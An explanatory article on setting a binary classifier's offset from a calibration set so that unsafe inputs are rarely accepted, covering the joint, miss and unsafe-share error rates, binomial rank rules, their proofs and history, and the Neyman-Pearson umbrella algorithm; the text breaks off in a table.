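# Choosing a classifier's decision offset from a calibration set so that unsafe inputs are rarely marked safe

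## The offset, the calibration set and three error rates

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. In safety work the classes are often "safe" and "unsafe". For example, a braking manoeuvre may end without a collision or with one, and a chest X-ray may come from a healthy patient or from one with pneumonia. Most such classifiers use a decision function f to compute a number f(x) for each input x, then compare that number with a cut-off. An engineer can make a trained classifier stricter or laxer without retraining it by adding a constant, the offset ρ (rho), to the decision function. The problem is to choose ρ so that the classifier rarely marks an unsafe input as safe, and to know how rarely this happens and with what confidence.

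One solution is to choose the offset using a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training and used only for this purpose. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) gave this approach a general form. Much of the later work comes from the same circle of engineers at Italy's National Research Council and the University of Seville. The paper's guarantee holds for any classifier with a decision function and needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. However, it depends on how the calibration examples were collected, and it limits one particular error rate, which readers easily mistake for two others.

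### Inputs on a line

The classifier accepts an input (marks it as safe) when f(x) + ρ is negative, and rejects it otherwise.

We can draw each input as a dot on a horizontal line at its value f(x). A decent classifier puts most safe inputs to the left of zero and most unsafe ones to the right, with some of both mixed in the middle. An offset of 0.5 moves every dot half a unit to the right, while the cut-off stays at zero. A dot at −0.3 moves to 0.2, so the classifier now rejects that input, while a dot at −0.8 moves to −0.3 and stays on the safe side.

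Each input has exactly one offset that moves its dot to zero, called its boundary offset. When ρ is added to the decision function, the boundary offset equals −f(x), so the dot at −0.8 has a boundary offset of 0.8. The classifier accepts an input exactly when ρ is smaller than the input's boundary offset. If the two are equal, the classifier rejects the input because the sum is zero, not below zero. An input with a large boundary offset is therefore far on the safe side of the decision boundary, while an input with a negative boundary offset is rejected even when ρ is zero.

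Rejecting an unsafe input with a large boundary offset can mean rejecting many safe inputs too. If an unsafe input sits at −2, only an offset ρ of 2 or more rejects it, and that offset also rejects every safe input to the right of −2. Changing ρ shifts every input by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so it can't fix a bad ranking learned in training. It only determines how many safe inputs the user gives up to keep the unsafe ones out.

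An offset can be used with very different kinds of classifier. A support vector machine looks for the widest gap between two classes. Its decision function has the form w·φ(x) − b, where φ(x) is a list of features of the input and training supplies the weights w and the constant b. When the features are the raw inputs, the boundary is flat and adding ρ moves it parallel to itself. When the boundary is curved, adding ρ shrinks or enlarges the accepted region. *A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification* (Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to neural networks that sort images. The network outputs an estimated probability between 0 and 1 that the image belongs to the unsafe class, and subtracting one half gives a decision function with the right sign. An image with an output of 0.2 then has a boundary offset of 0.3. The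 offset doesn't have to be simply added to the decision function, because the 2023 theorem only requires that, for each input, the function rise continuously with ρ from below zero to above it.

With the convention above, a larger ρ always means a stricter classifier. In some related work, ρ is instead a kind of radius, so a larger value widens the accepted region.

### Why the offset needs fresh examples

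Training pushes examples towards the correct side of the boundary, so the training data is a poor basis for choosing the offset, even though using it would take less work. Training the support vector machine in the 2023 paper, for instance, penalizes every unsafe example with a decision value below 1. Unsafe training examples therefore tend to have smaller boundary offsets than unsafe inputs outside the training set. A flexible enough model can give all the unsafe training examples positive decision values, and someone looking only at the training set would conclude that the classifier makes no mistakes.

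The calibration examples must also be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that each example comes from the same population as the inputs the guarantee will cover, with the same mix of easy and hard, safe and unsafe cases. Independent means that knowing one example gives no information about the next. A thousand frames cut from ten videos are not independent, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A random sample with extra unsafe cases added no longer has the population's mix.

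The calibration set should come from the population the classifier will face in use. Carlevaro and colleagues stress that this population need not match the training population. A team can therefore train on cheap simulated data and calibrate on a smaller number of real cases.

### Two layers of probability

Once ρ is chosen, the classifier's true rate of unsafe acceptances on future inputs is fixed but unknown. The calibration set gives an estimate of that rate, and the estimate depends on which examples happened to be sampled.

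Suppose a team draws 1,000 calibration inputs and picks an offset at which 10 unsafe ones, or 1% of the sample, are accepted. In roughly half of such draws, the true rate at that offset is above 1%. The team therefore needs a margin, which it can size with a binomial rule. Even with a margin, some calibration sets will by chance contain unusually few of the deceptive unsafe inputs, and the offset chosen from them will be too lax.

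So the guarantee has one probability inside another. Writing ε for the target rate and δ for the failure chance:

Pr over calibration sets { Pr over future inputs { unsafe and accepted } ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over future inputs with the offset held fixed, and the outer one is over draws of the calibration set. Suppose ε = 1% and δ = 5%, and a hundred teams each draw their own calibration set and apply the same valid rule. On average, at least 95 of them will get an offset whose true rate is 1% or less. The rest will get an offset whose true rate is above 1%, and they cannot tell this from their calibration data. So δ limits how often the procedure produces an offset that misses the target, not the chance that a given accepted input is unsafe.

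Conformal prediction, a related technique, gives each input a set of plausible labels. In its basic form, it guarantees that the set will contain the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, taken over both the calibration draw and the new input. Because there is no separate δ, a calibration set that leads to 3% errors can be offset in the average by several that lead to 0.2%. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) builds safe regions from this basic version and mentions an alternative called (ε, δ)-validity, which keeps the error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw. Someone who will calibrate once and then run the classifier for a year probably wants this alternative, because the basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and may not hold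 for the one they drew.

### Joint rate, miss rate, unsafe share

"Unsafe inputs are accepted at most 1% of the time" can mean three things, depending on what the 1% is a percentage of.

| Rate | Unsafe acceptances as a share of | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rate | all inputs | Pr(unsafe and accepted) |
| Miss rate | unsafe inputs | Pr(accepted, given unsafe) |
| Unsafe share | accepted inputs | Pr(unsafe, given accepted) |

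Two further quantities connect them. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are unsafe, and the acceptance rate is the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts. Then:

miss rate = joint rate ÷ base rate

unsafe share = joint rate ÷ acceptance rate

Neither divisor can exceed one, so the joint rate is never larger than the miss rate or the unsafe share. Capping either of those at 1% therefore also caps the joint rate at 1%, but capping the joint rate at 1% does not guarantee that either of the others stays below 1%.

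If 200 of 10,000 inputs are unsafe, the base rate is 2%. At a joint rate of 1%, the classifier marks 100 unsafe inputs safe, which is half of them, so the miss rate is 50%. For a miss rate of 1%, it could mark only 2 of the 200 safe, a joint rate of 0.02%.

The unsafe share also depends on how many safe inputs the classifier accepts. If it accepts 100 unsafe inputs and 90% of the 9,800 safe ones (8,820), the unsafe share is 100 in 8,920, about 1.1%. If it accepts the same 100 unsafe inputs but only 10% of the safe ones, the unsafe share is 100 in 1,080, about 9.3%. The joint rate is the same in both cases. Even if the classifier accepted every safe input, the unsafe share would be 100 in 9,900, just above 1%.

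Accepting half of the inputs at random also meets this target, since on average 100 of the 200 unsafe inputs get through, for a joint rate of 1%. Accepting every input meets a target of 2%. The 2023 theorem includes this case, since it prescribes the whole input space as the safe region when a calibration set contains too few unsafe examples. In one of the paper's illustrations, the authors drew safe and unsafe points with equal probability and varied ε from 0.01 to 0.5. At ε = 0.5, a classifier that accepts every point meets the target.

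Rejecting every input also satisfies the bound. Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues make this point in *Ensuring Safe Social Navigation via Explainable Probabilistic and Conformal Safety Regions* about the region of settings in which simulated robots avoid collisions. The joint rate and the miss rate are then both zero, and the unsafe share is undefined because no inputs are accepted.

### Choosing the rate to bound

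The joint rate suits an operator who can tolerate a limited number of incidents. If the operator handles 10,000 inputs a day and can tolerate 100 unsafe acceptances, the joint target is 1%. The operator can convert the joint rate directly into expected harm per day, as long as each unsafe acceptance does about the same harm and the share of unsafe inputs holds steady.

The base rate of unsafe inputs often changes. If a classifier with a fixed offset misses 50% of unsafe inputs and accepts 90% of safe ones, a rise from 200 to 1,000 unsafe inputs in every 10,000 increases the number of unsafe inputs it accepts from 100 to 500. The joint rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the unsafe share of accepted inputs rises from 1.1% to 5.8%. The miss rate stays at 50% as long as the new unsafe inputs resemble the old ones, so it is the natural choice when the base rate is unknown or drifting, or when an adversary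 decides how many unsafe inputs to send. It is also the better choice when unsafe inputs are rare and each one matters. For example, a clinic testing for a serious disease would not be content to miss half of the patients who have it just because the disease is rare.

The unsafe share is the fraction of accepted inputs that are unsafe. It matters to people who see only what the classifier accepted, such as a technician who wants to know what fraction of the accepted components are faulty. It is the hardest of the three error rates to control, because moving the offset changes both the number of unsafe acceptances and the total number of acceptances. A stricter offset usually lowers the unsafe share, but it can raise it if the classifier's most confident acceptances include a cluster of unsafe inputs. Bounding the unsafe share takes more than a single ranked list of unsafe examples.

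An even stricter standard applies to each input separately. *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2025) defines a region that contains an input x only if the probability of "safe" given x is at least 1 − ε. If every accepted input meets this standard, then the unsafe share, which is an average over accepted inputs, is at most ε, and so is the joint rate. The converse is false, because a region with an unsafe share of 1% may contain a small group of inputs that are unsafe 30% of the time if the rest are nearly all safe.

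The same paper shows how the base rate enters the offset. For data from exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson, the region has a fixed shape, and the base rate and ε only move its edge. Take as decision function the logarithm of how much likelier x is among unsafe inputs than among safe ones. With π for the base rate, and in the sign convention above, the required offset is

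ρ = ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε) − ln((1 − π) ÷ π)

With ε = 1%, the formula gives an offset of about 0.70 at a base rate of 2% and about 2.40 at a base rate of 10%. Under this standard, a fivefold rise in the share of unsafe inputs requires a considerably stricter classifier, while a target for the miss rate would leave the offset unchanged. Using the formula requires knowing the two distributions or having learned the shape of the region well. Calibration does not require this knowledge, but it guarantees nothing about individual inputs.

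### How the rates get mixed up in print

Papers on this method do not always distinguish the rates. In the 2023 paper, Carlevaro and colleagues define their safe region by a formula for the joint probability that an input is unsafe and lies in the region. Directly below, they describe this as the probability of an unsafe input "conditioned to the event" that the input lies in the region, which is the unsafe share. The theorem limits the joint probability, because its proof ranks all the calibration inputs together, with every safe one at the bottom of the list, and so limits a percentage of all inputs.

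The gap appears in the paper's own experiments, which simulated convoys of vehicles in which the leader brakes, with a collision as the unsafe outcome. For ε = 1% the calibration set had 10,320 examples, and the rank rule for that size leaves 51 unsafe examples accepted. One of the support vector machines accepted only 825 safe calibration examples. The joint rate within the calibration set was therefore 51 in 10,320, about 0.5%, which is under the target. But the unsafe share of accepted examples was 51 in 876, or 5.8%, nearly six times what the verbal description implies.

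The same slip appears in later papers. In the 2024 paper on conformal prediction, Carlevaro and colleagues again prove a joint bound and again describe it in the abstract as holding "for points belonging to this set". In *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025), Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues state the conditional bound explicitly, as Pr(unsafe, given accepted) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − δ, and refer to the 2023 paper for the details. But the 2023 paper proves only the joint bound, which is weaker. If the joint rate is at most 10% and the classifier accepts 40% of inputs, the unsafe share of accepted inputs can be as high as 25%.

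Narteni and colleagues confuse a different pair, the joint rate and the miss rate. Their formula is the correct joint one, but they describe the aim as bounding the rate of false positives, meaning collisions predicted as non-collisions. They compute this rate as a share of all collisions, which makes it a miss rate, and compare it with ε. The error is fairly harmless when the miss rate is below ε, because the joint rate cannot exceed the miss rate and so meets its target too. But the theorem does not guarantee a miss rate below ε, so a miss rate above ε would not contradict it.

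"False positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here because their meaning depends on which class an author calls positive. Narteni and colleagues call an unsafe input marked safe a false positive. In the image-classification paper, Carlevaro and colleagues prove the same bound but call the same event a false negative. They also report that, for chest X-rays with ε = 1%, "at most 1%" of pneumonia images are still classified as normal, which reads most naturally as a miss rate.

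The class that plays the role of "safe" in a bound can be the dangerous one. In the conformal paper's network security application, that class is the presence of a hidden data tunnel, so the bound limits how often harmless traffic sets off the alarm. It does not limit missed intrusions, which most readers would expect a safety guarantee to cover. Before using any published bound of this kind, it is worth checking which event the formula describes and what its denominator is.

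### A calibration set of 1,000

One example can illustrate the rest of the method. A team with a trained classifier draws 1,000 calibration inputs at random from the stream the classifier will receive. Experts label 100 of them unsafe and 900 safe.

The classifier assigns each of the 100 unsafe inputs a boundary offset, and the team sorts these offsets from largest to smallest. The largest belongs to the unsafe input that the classifier rates safest. If the team sets ρ equal to the largest boundary offset, the classifier rejects all 100. If the team uses the second largest, the classifier still accepts one unsafe input, and so on down the list, provided no two boundary offsets are equal. The rank of the chosen offset is the discarding parameter, r, and the classifier accepts r − 1 unsafe inputs. The 900 safe inputs are not in this list, but the team can use them to compare choices of ρ by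 counting how many the classifier still accepts.

In this sample, a joint rate of 1% means 10 accepted unsafe inputs, and a miss rate of 1% means one. The unsafe share also depends on how many safe inputs the classifier accepts. If it accepts 810, the share is just under 1% with 8 accepted unsafe inputs and over 1% with 9. These are counts from one sample and don't include the margin that a guarantee about future inputs requires.

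The base rate in the sample is 10%, so a joint target of 1% allows a miss rate of about 10%. In the earlier example, where the base rate was 2%, the same target allowed a miss rate of 50%. The 10% figure is uncertain because the base rate is estimated from a sample of 1,000 inputs, 100 of them unsafe. The true base rate could easily be 8% or 12%, and at 8% the same target would allow a miss rate of 12.5%.

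## Computing the offset from a mixed calibration set

The team with 1,000 calibration inputs must now decide how far down its sorted list of 100 boundary offsets to go. The theorem that Carlevaro and colleagues proved in 2023 gives the position on the list for a given target joint rate and failure chance.

### The procedure

The calibration set has to be mixed, meaning it contains safe and unsafe inputs in whatever numbers random sampling produced. The procedure has four steps.

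1. Fix the target joint rate ε and the failure chance δ.
2. Let n be the number of calibration inputs, counting the safe ones as well as the unsafe ones. Find the largest whole number r for which B(r − 1; n, ε) ≤ δ.
3. Compute the boundary offset of every unsafe calibration input.
4. Sort these boundary offsets from largest to smallest and use the r-th as the offset ρ. If the set contains fewer than r unsafe inputs, accept every input.

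Step 2 uses the binomial tail:

B(k; n, ε) = Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The sum is the probability of at most k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. The theorem holds for every r that satisfies the inequality, and the largest such r gives the least strict offset. Because the sum grows with k, a short program can find this r by raising r from 1 until the sum exceeds δ and then subtracting 1. Since r depends only on n, ε and δ, the team can compute it before the experts label any inputs.

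With ε = 1%, δ = 5% and n = 1,000, the tail takes these values:

| Rank r | Unsafe examples still accepted | B(r − 1; 1000, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.9% |
| 6 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 45.7% |
| 11 | 10 | 58.3% |

The tail is below 5% at r = 5 and above 5% at r = 6, so the team uses r = 5. If the sorted list begins 2.1, 1.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, the offset is the fifth value, 0.7. The classifier then accepts the four unsafe examples with larger boundary offsets and rejects the other 96.

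Four accepted examples are 0.4% of the calibration set, less than half the target of 1%. Without a margin, a team would accept ten unsafe examples, which is 1% of 1,000, by lowering the offset to the eleventh boundary offset. The true joint rate at that offset is above 1% in 58% of calibration draws (last row of the table). This is partly because the eleventh boundary offset is the laxest offset that lets exactly ten through. An offset just below the tenth boundary offset would also let ten through, but it would fail in about 46% of draws, which is still far above 5%.

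The same binomial tail formula gives the chance that the true joint rate exceeds any other level. For the team's rule (r = 5), the chance that it exceeds 1.5% is B(4; 1000, 0.015), or about 0.08%. For the naive rule (r = 11), the chance is about 12%. Averaged over calibration draws, the true joint rate is close to r ÷ (n + 1), which is 0.5% for the team's rule and 1.1% for the naive one.

Carlevaro and colleagues also give a shortcut in which r is half of εn, rounded up. It gives r = 5 here too, but its sample-size formula requires more than 2,000 inputs, whereas the exact tail shows that 1,000 are enough. If δ is small enough, no r works. Carlevaro and colleagues set δ to one in a million in an illustration with simulated points. With only 1,000 inputs and a target of 1%, even r = 1, which rejects every unsafe example in the set, has a failure chance of 43 in a million.

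The 2023 paper's definition of the r-th value, which it calls the generalized max, contains a slip that could mislead anyone writing code from it. The definition says "the r-smallest value" of a collection, but the rest of the sentence and the sorting that follows show that the r-th largest is meant. Carlevaro and colleagues wrote "r-greatest" in their later paper on image classification. If the team followed the original wording literally, it would use the fifth-smallest boundary offset, and the classifier would accept 95 of the 100 unsafe examples.

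### Scalable classifiers

The procedure assumes that each input has exactly one boundary offset. Carlevaro and colleagues call a classifier scalable if its decision function, written f(x, ρ) to include the offset, meets two conditions for every input x:

- f(x, ρ) is continuous and strictly increasing in ρ.
- f(x, ρ) is below zero when ρ is low enough and above zero when ρ is high enough.

A continuous function that goes from negative to positive must cross zero, and a strictly increasing one can cross only once. The crossing point is the boundary offset.

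Adding the offset ρ to an ordinary decision function always meets both conditions, but ρ can also enter the function in other ways. In the table below, φ(x) is the features of the input; w, b and R are quantities fixed in training; and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| Classifier | f(x, ρ) | Boundary offset of x |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | w·φ(x) − b + ρ | b − w·φ(x) |
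| Support vector data description | ‖φ(x) − w‖² − (R² − ρ) | R² − ‖φ(x) − w‖² |
| Logistic regression | ½ − 1 ÷ (1 + exp(w·φ(x) − b + ρ)) | b − w·φ(x) |
| Neural network with sigmoid output | σ(h(x)) − ½ + ρ | ½ − σ(h(x)) |

Support vector data description encloses the safe training examples in a ball with centre w and radius R, leaving some outside if that allows a better fit. The classifier accepts inputs inside the ball. Raising ρ reduces the squared radius from R² to R² − ρ, so the classifier accepts only inputs nearer to the centre. Once ρ reaches R², the ball is empty and the classifier rejects everything. A negative ρ enlarges the ball.

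Logistic regression estimates the probability that an input is safe, and its decision function is one half minus that estimate. Carlevaro and colleagues put ρ inside the exponential instead of adding it at the end. The decision function then runs from −½ to ½ as ρ increases, so it changes sign as required. The boundary offset is the logarithm of the estimated odds that the input is safe. With an offset of 0.7, the classifier accepts an input only if those estimated odds are above about 2 to 1. The theorem doesn't require the estimated odds to be accurate.

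In the neural network, h(x) is the last layer's output before the sigmoid, and σ(h(x)) is the estimated probability that the input is unsafe. The boundary offset lies between −½ and ½, so an offset of 0.7, a moderate value for logistic regression, would make the network reject every input. Offsets from different kinds of classifier are therefore not comparable.

After calibration, the classifier accepts an input exactly when the input's boundary offset is larger than that of the r-th unsafe example. Any change to the decision function that preserves the order of the boundary offsets therefore leaves the accepted region the same, even though ρ changes. For example, logistic regression produces the same region whether ρ is inside the exponential or added at the end.

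Rounding can create ties. In single-precision arithmetic, ½ − σ(h(x)) rounds to exactly 0.5 whenever the network's output, σ(h(x)), is below about one in a hundred million. If five or more unsafe examples have outputs that small, the team's offset is 0.5 and the classifier rejects everything. Ranking the inputs by −h(x) avoids most of these ties, because h(x) still differs between these inputs.

### Why the r-th largest value is high enough

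The proof depends on the following lemma. Let v be the r-th largest of n independent draws from a population. If B(r − 1; n, ε) ≤ δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the population lies above v.

The argument is easiest to follow when the population's values spread continuously, with no two members sharing a value.

1. Let q be the value that exactly a fraction ε of the population exceeds. Statisticians call it the upper ε-quantile. For ε = 1%, it marks off the top 1% of the population.
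2. If v is at or above q, at most a fraction ε of the population lies above v, and the claim holds.
3. So the claim fails only if v is below q.
4. For v to be below q, at most r − 1 of the n draws can have reached q. If r of them had, the r-th largest would have reached it too.
5. Each draw reaches q with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability that at most r − 1 of them do is B(r − 1; n, ε), and step 2 of the procedure chose r to keep this at or below δ.

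With n = 1,000 and ε = 1%, about ten draws should land in the top 1% of the population. The fifth-largest draw is below the top 1% only when four or fewer draws land there, which happens in 2.9% of cases. The naive rule uses the eleventh-largest draw, which is below the top 1% whenever ten or fewer land there, and this happens in 58% of cases. For continuous populations, these percentages are exact failure rates rather than upper bounds.

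If many members of the population share a value, there may be no value with exactly a fraction ε of the population above it. In that case, let q be the lowest value with at most a fraction ε above it. At least a fraction ε then lies at or above q, so each draw is at or above q with probability p ≥ ε. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, proved that the binomial tail falls as the success probability rises, by showing its derivative is negative. Hence B(r − 1; n, p) is at most B(r − 1; n, ε), so ties cannot raise the chance of failure.

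The 2023 paper describes the lemma as showing that the generalized max is "a good approximation of the true maximum". This is a little misleading, since the fifth-largest of 1,000 values estimates the value that about 0.5% of the population exceeds, and the true maximum may be far above it. In the image-classification paper, Carlevaro and colleagues refer to a quantile of the distribution, which is more accurate.

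### Why the bound is on the joint rate

The lemma applies to whatever population the n values come from. If the team applied it to the 100 unsafe boundary offsets alone, the population would be unsafe inputs, n would be 100, and the lemma would bound the miss rate. To bound the joint rate, the team needs a value for each of the 1,000 calibration inputs, including the safe ones.

Carlevaro and colleagues give every safe input the lowest possible value. A boundary offset can be any number, however negative, so they first squeeze the boundary offsets into the interval between −1 and 1 and then put the safe inputs at −1. Writing ρ̄ for an input's boundary offset, the value is

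−1 if the input is safe

ρ̄ ÷ (1 + |ρ̄|) if the input is unsafe

An unsafe input with a boundary offset of 1 gets the value 0.5, and one with a boundary offset of −3 gets −0.75. The formula preserves the order of the unsafe inputs and keeps all their values above −1.

Sorting all 1,000 values from largest to smallest puts the 100 unsafe inputs first, in the same order as before, followed by 900 copies of −1. The fifth-largest value therefore belongs to the fifth unsafe example, whose boundary offset is the chosen ρ. By the lemma, with probability at least 95% over calibration draws, a new input from the stream has at most a 1% chance of exceeding this value.

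A new input has a value larger than ρ exactly when it is unsafe and the classifier accepts it. Every safe input gets −1, and the classifier accepts an input when its boundary offset is larger than ρ. The probability of a larger value, taken over all inputs, is therefore the joint rate.

In this argument, the safe examples affect the offset only through their number, but the effect is large, and a careless team could loosen the offset by accident. Suppose the team adds 1,000 more safe inputs from an archive, bringing n to 2,000. The rule now gives r = 13 instead of 5, and the classifier accepts 12 of the same 100 unsafe examples, although neither the classifier nor the stream has changed. If 10% of the stream is unsafe, accepting 12% of unsafe inputs gives a joint rate of about 1.2%, which is above the target. The laxer offset would have been right if 2,000 random draws from the stream had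 contained only 100 unsafe inputs, because unsafe inputs would then make up about 5% of the stream and the joint rate would be about 0.6%.

### Fewer than r unsafe examples

Suppose instead that only four of the 1,000 calibration inputs are unsafe. The list then has no fifth boundary offset, so the theorem's rule is to accept every input.

The proof covers this case without extra argument. Four values lie above −1 and the other 996 equal −1, so the fifth-largest value is −1. By the lemma, with the usual confidence, a new input has a value above −1 with probability at most 1%. Every unsafe input has a value above −1 and no safe one does, so at most 1% of all inputs are unsafe. A classifier that accepts everything has a joint rate equal to this base rate, so it meets the target.

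The conclusion can be wrong, but the failure probability already accounts for this. If the true base rate were just above 1%, about 2.9% of calibration draws would contain four or fewer unsafe inputs, and this share would be smaller at higher base rates. If the true base rate is 1% or below, every offset meets the target, so the procedure cannot fail.

Someone who wants to catch unsafe inputs may still find the result absurd. Suppose a disease affects 0.3% of the people a clinic screens. A random calibration set of 1,000 people contains four or fewer patients about 82% of the time. In those cases, a clinic that follows the theorem marks everyone healthy and misses every patient, even though the bound on the joint rate holds.

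The theorem does not require the clinic to follow that advice. Accepting fewer inputs cannot raise the joint rate, so if accepting everything meets the target, any stricter offset does too. The clinic could leave the offset at zero, or use the largest boundary offset among its few patients, and still keep the guarantee. But it could not use the guarantee to choose among those offsets.

Lowering ε may not help either. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 5%, no r satisfies the inequality when ε is below about 0.3%, and a classifier that meets the 0.3% target could still miss every patient. The clinic needs a bound on the miss rate instead.

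### From factory tolerances to classifiers

The lemma is much older than its use with classifiers. Samuel Wilks, a statistician at Princeton, published the idea in 1941 in a paper on sample sizes for setting tolerance limits. According to the biographical article *Wilks, S. S.*, by Frederick Mosteller, the question came from Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who wanted to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. Wilks found that the smallest and largest measurements in a sample support a statement about how much of the population lies between them, for any continuous distribution.

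Mosteller gives the example of a sample of ten, where the smallest and largest values enclose at least 80% of the population with probability 0.62. The binomial tail gives the same figure. The fraction of the population outside these two values has the same distribution as the fraction above the second-largest value, so the chance of failure is the one for r = 2, which is B(1; 10, 0.2), or 0.38. A manufacturer that cares only about parts that are too large can use the largest measurement alone as an upper limit. The chance of failure is then B(0; 10, 0.2), or 0.11, so at least 80% of parts are no larger than the limit with probability 0.89.

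Abraham Wald extended the method in 1943, and Henry Scheffé and John Tukey gave a formula for sample sizes in 1944. *Order statistics*, a 1948 survey by Wilks, cites both. By the 1970s the method was a routine industrial tool. In a 1977 paper with tables of sample sizes, R. L. Kirkpatrick, a statistician at the manufacturer Bendix, defined the one-sided upper tolerance limit as the m-th largest value in the sample. This is the r-th largest boundary offset, with m in place of r.

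The lemma came to classifiers from control engineering. Teodoro Alamo, José Manzano and Eduardo Camacho stated it in its present form, with a discarding parameter, in a 2018 book chapter on robust design. *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design* (2020) repeats their statement and builds on it in model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a few moves ahead and carries out only the first. The lemma helps decide how much to tighten the controller's constraints so that random disturbances rarely push the system past its limits.

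Mammarella, Mirasierra and colleagues (2021), in *Chance constrained sets approximation*, use the lemma to choose the size of a region, and call the method probabilistic scaling. They want to find a set of designs, such as controller settings, each of which violates its requirements with probability at most ε under random conditions. Computing this set exactly is usually intractable, so they start from a simple shape, such as a box around a promising design, and draw random conditions. For each draw, they find the largest size at which the whole box meets the requirements, then use one of the smallest of these sizes. The box corresponds to the trained classifier, and its size to the offset.

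The box can shrink only as far as its centre, so the method has to assume that the central design meets the target. A classifier doesn't need this assumption, because a large enough offset makes it reject every input.

Mammarella and colleagues prove the lemma by another route, which shows why it matters that calibration tunes only one number. They treat the choice of size as an optimization problem with random constraints, in which the engineer may discard a few constraints to get a better solution. For convex problems, a class of well-behaved optimization problems, an earlier result bounds the chance that the solution breaks the target. With d adjustable numbers and s discarded constraints, the bound is

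C(d + s − 1, d − 1) · B(d + s − 1; n, ε)

When d = 1, the first factor is 1 and the formula reduces to B(s; n, ε). In the running example, discarding four constraints again gives 2.9%. With two adjustable numbers (d = 2) and the same four discarded constraints, the formula gives 5 × 6.6%, or about 33%. This is only an upper bound, but the guarantee can weaken quickly when we use the same data to set more than one number.

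The number of calibration samples needed does not depend on how many parameters were fixed beforehand. Mammarella and colleagues work out a control problem with 25 design variables, ε = 5% and δ = one in a million. A general bound from statistical learning theory, which has to cover every possible design at once, requires 114,530 samples, while their scaling method needs 2,065, whatever the number of variables. For the same reason, a calibration set large enough for a support vector machine with a few dozen weights is also large enough for a neural network with millions, as long as training has fixed all the weights before calibration begins.

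These papers define r differently. Mammarella and colleagues use it for the number of discarded samples, so their condition is B(r; n, ε) ≤ δ and they take the value at rank r + 1. In the running example, their r is 4 and Carlevaro and colleagues' r is 5, and both give the fifth value. Taking r = 5 from Carlevaro and colleagues but then using rank r + 1 would give the sixth boundary offset, where the failure chance is 6.6% instead of 2.9%.

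## Computing the offset from unsafe examples alone

We can apply the lemma to the unsafe examples alone to get the bound on the miss rate that the screening clinic needs. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) turned this idea into a general procedure, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. It is named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of hypothesis testing limits the probability of the more serious of two errors and then makes the probability of the other as small as possible. The algorithm is called an "umbrella" because it works with any classifier that outputs a score, including logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests.

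The paper calls the protected class "class 0" and the error it limits the "type I error". Here class 0 is the unsafe class, the type I error is the miss rate, and the type II error is the share of safe inputs that the classifier rejects.

### The algorithm

The user supplies labelled examples, a target miss rate α and a failure chance δ.

1. Split the unsafe examples at random into two halves and set one half aside. Let n be the number of examples in it.
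2. Train a classifier on the other half together with all the safe examples. Its score should be higher for inputs that look safer.
3. Score the n unsafe examples that were set aside and sort the scores from smallest to largest, T(1) ≤ T(2) ≤ … ≤ T(n).
4. For each rank k from 1 to n, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)ʲ · αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, n.
5. Find the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ.
6. Accept a new input if its score is above T(k) for this k.

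The quantity v(k) is an upper bound on the chance that the true miss rate exceeds α when T(k) is the threshold. The bound is exact if the scores have a continuous distribution. It falls as k rises, so the smallest permitted k gives the least strict classifier.

A team that already has a trained classifier can skip the first two steps and use all its unsafe calibration examples in the third. The R function npc needs more data because it also trains the classifier. R Documentation's *npc {nproc}* lists defaults of 5% for both α and δ and a split ratio of one half. If a team passed it 100 unsafe examples, only 50 would be used to choose the threshold. Even the strictest rank would then have a 7.7% chance of failure, so no threshold would meet the default targets.

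The user can also repeat the random split several times and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. The proof covers only a single split, so for voting Tong and colleagues rely on simulations, in which the miss rate stayed under control and the type II error became smaller and less variable.

### The same rule counted from the other end

The formula for v(k) is the binomial tail from the mixed-set procedure, written in the opposite direction. To see this, let i = n − j and use the fact that C(n, j) = C(n, n − j):

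v(k) = Σ C(n, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, n − k

This sum is B(n − k; n, α). The k-th smallest of n scores is also the (n − k + 1)-th largest, so with r = n − k + 1,

v(k) = B(r − 1; n, α)

The proofs also match, although Tong and colleagues count the scores below the upper α-quantile and the earlier proof counts those at or above it.

A program written for one procedure therefore works for the other once n and the target rate are changed. In the mixed-set rule of Carlevaro and colleagues, n is the number of all calibration inputs and the target is the joint rate ε, while in the umbrella algorithm n is the number of unsafe inputs only and the target is the miss rate α. Both then use the r-th largest boundary offset among the unsafe examples.

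For the team with 100 unsafe examples, the tail takes these values:

| Rank r | Unsafe examples still accepted | Failure chance at α = 10% | Failure chance at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.4% | 43.6% |
| 6 | 5 | 5.8% | 61.6% |

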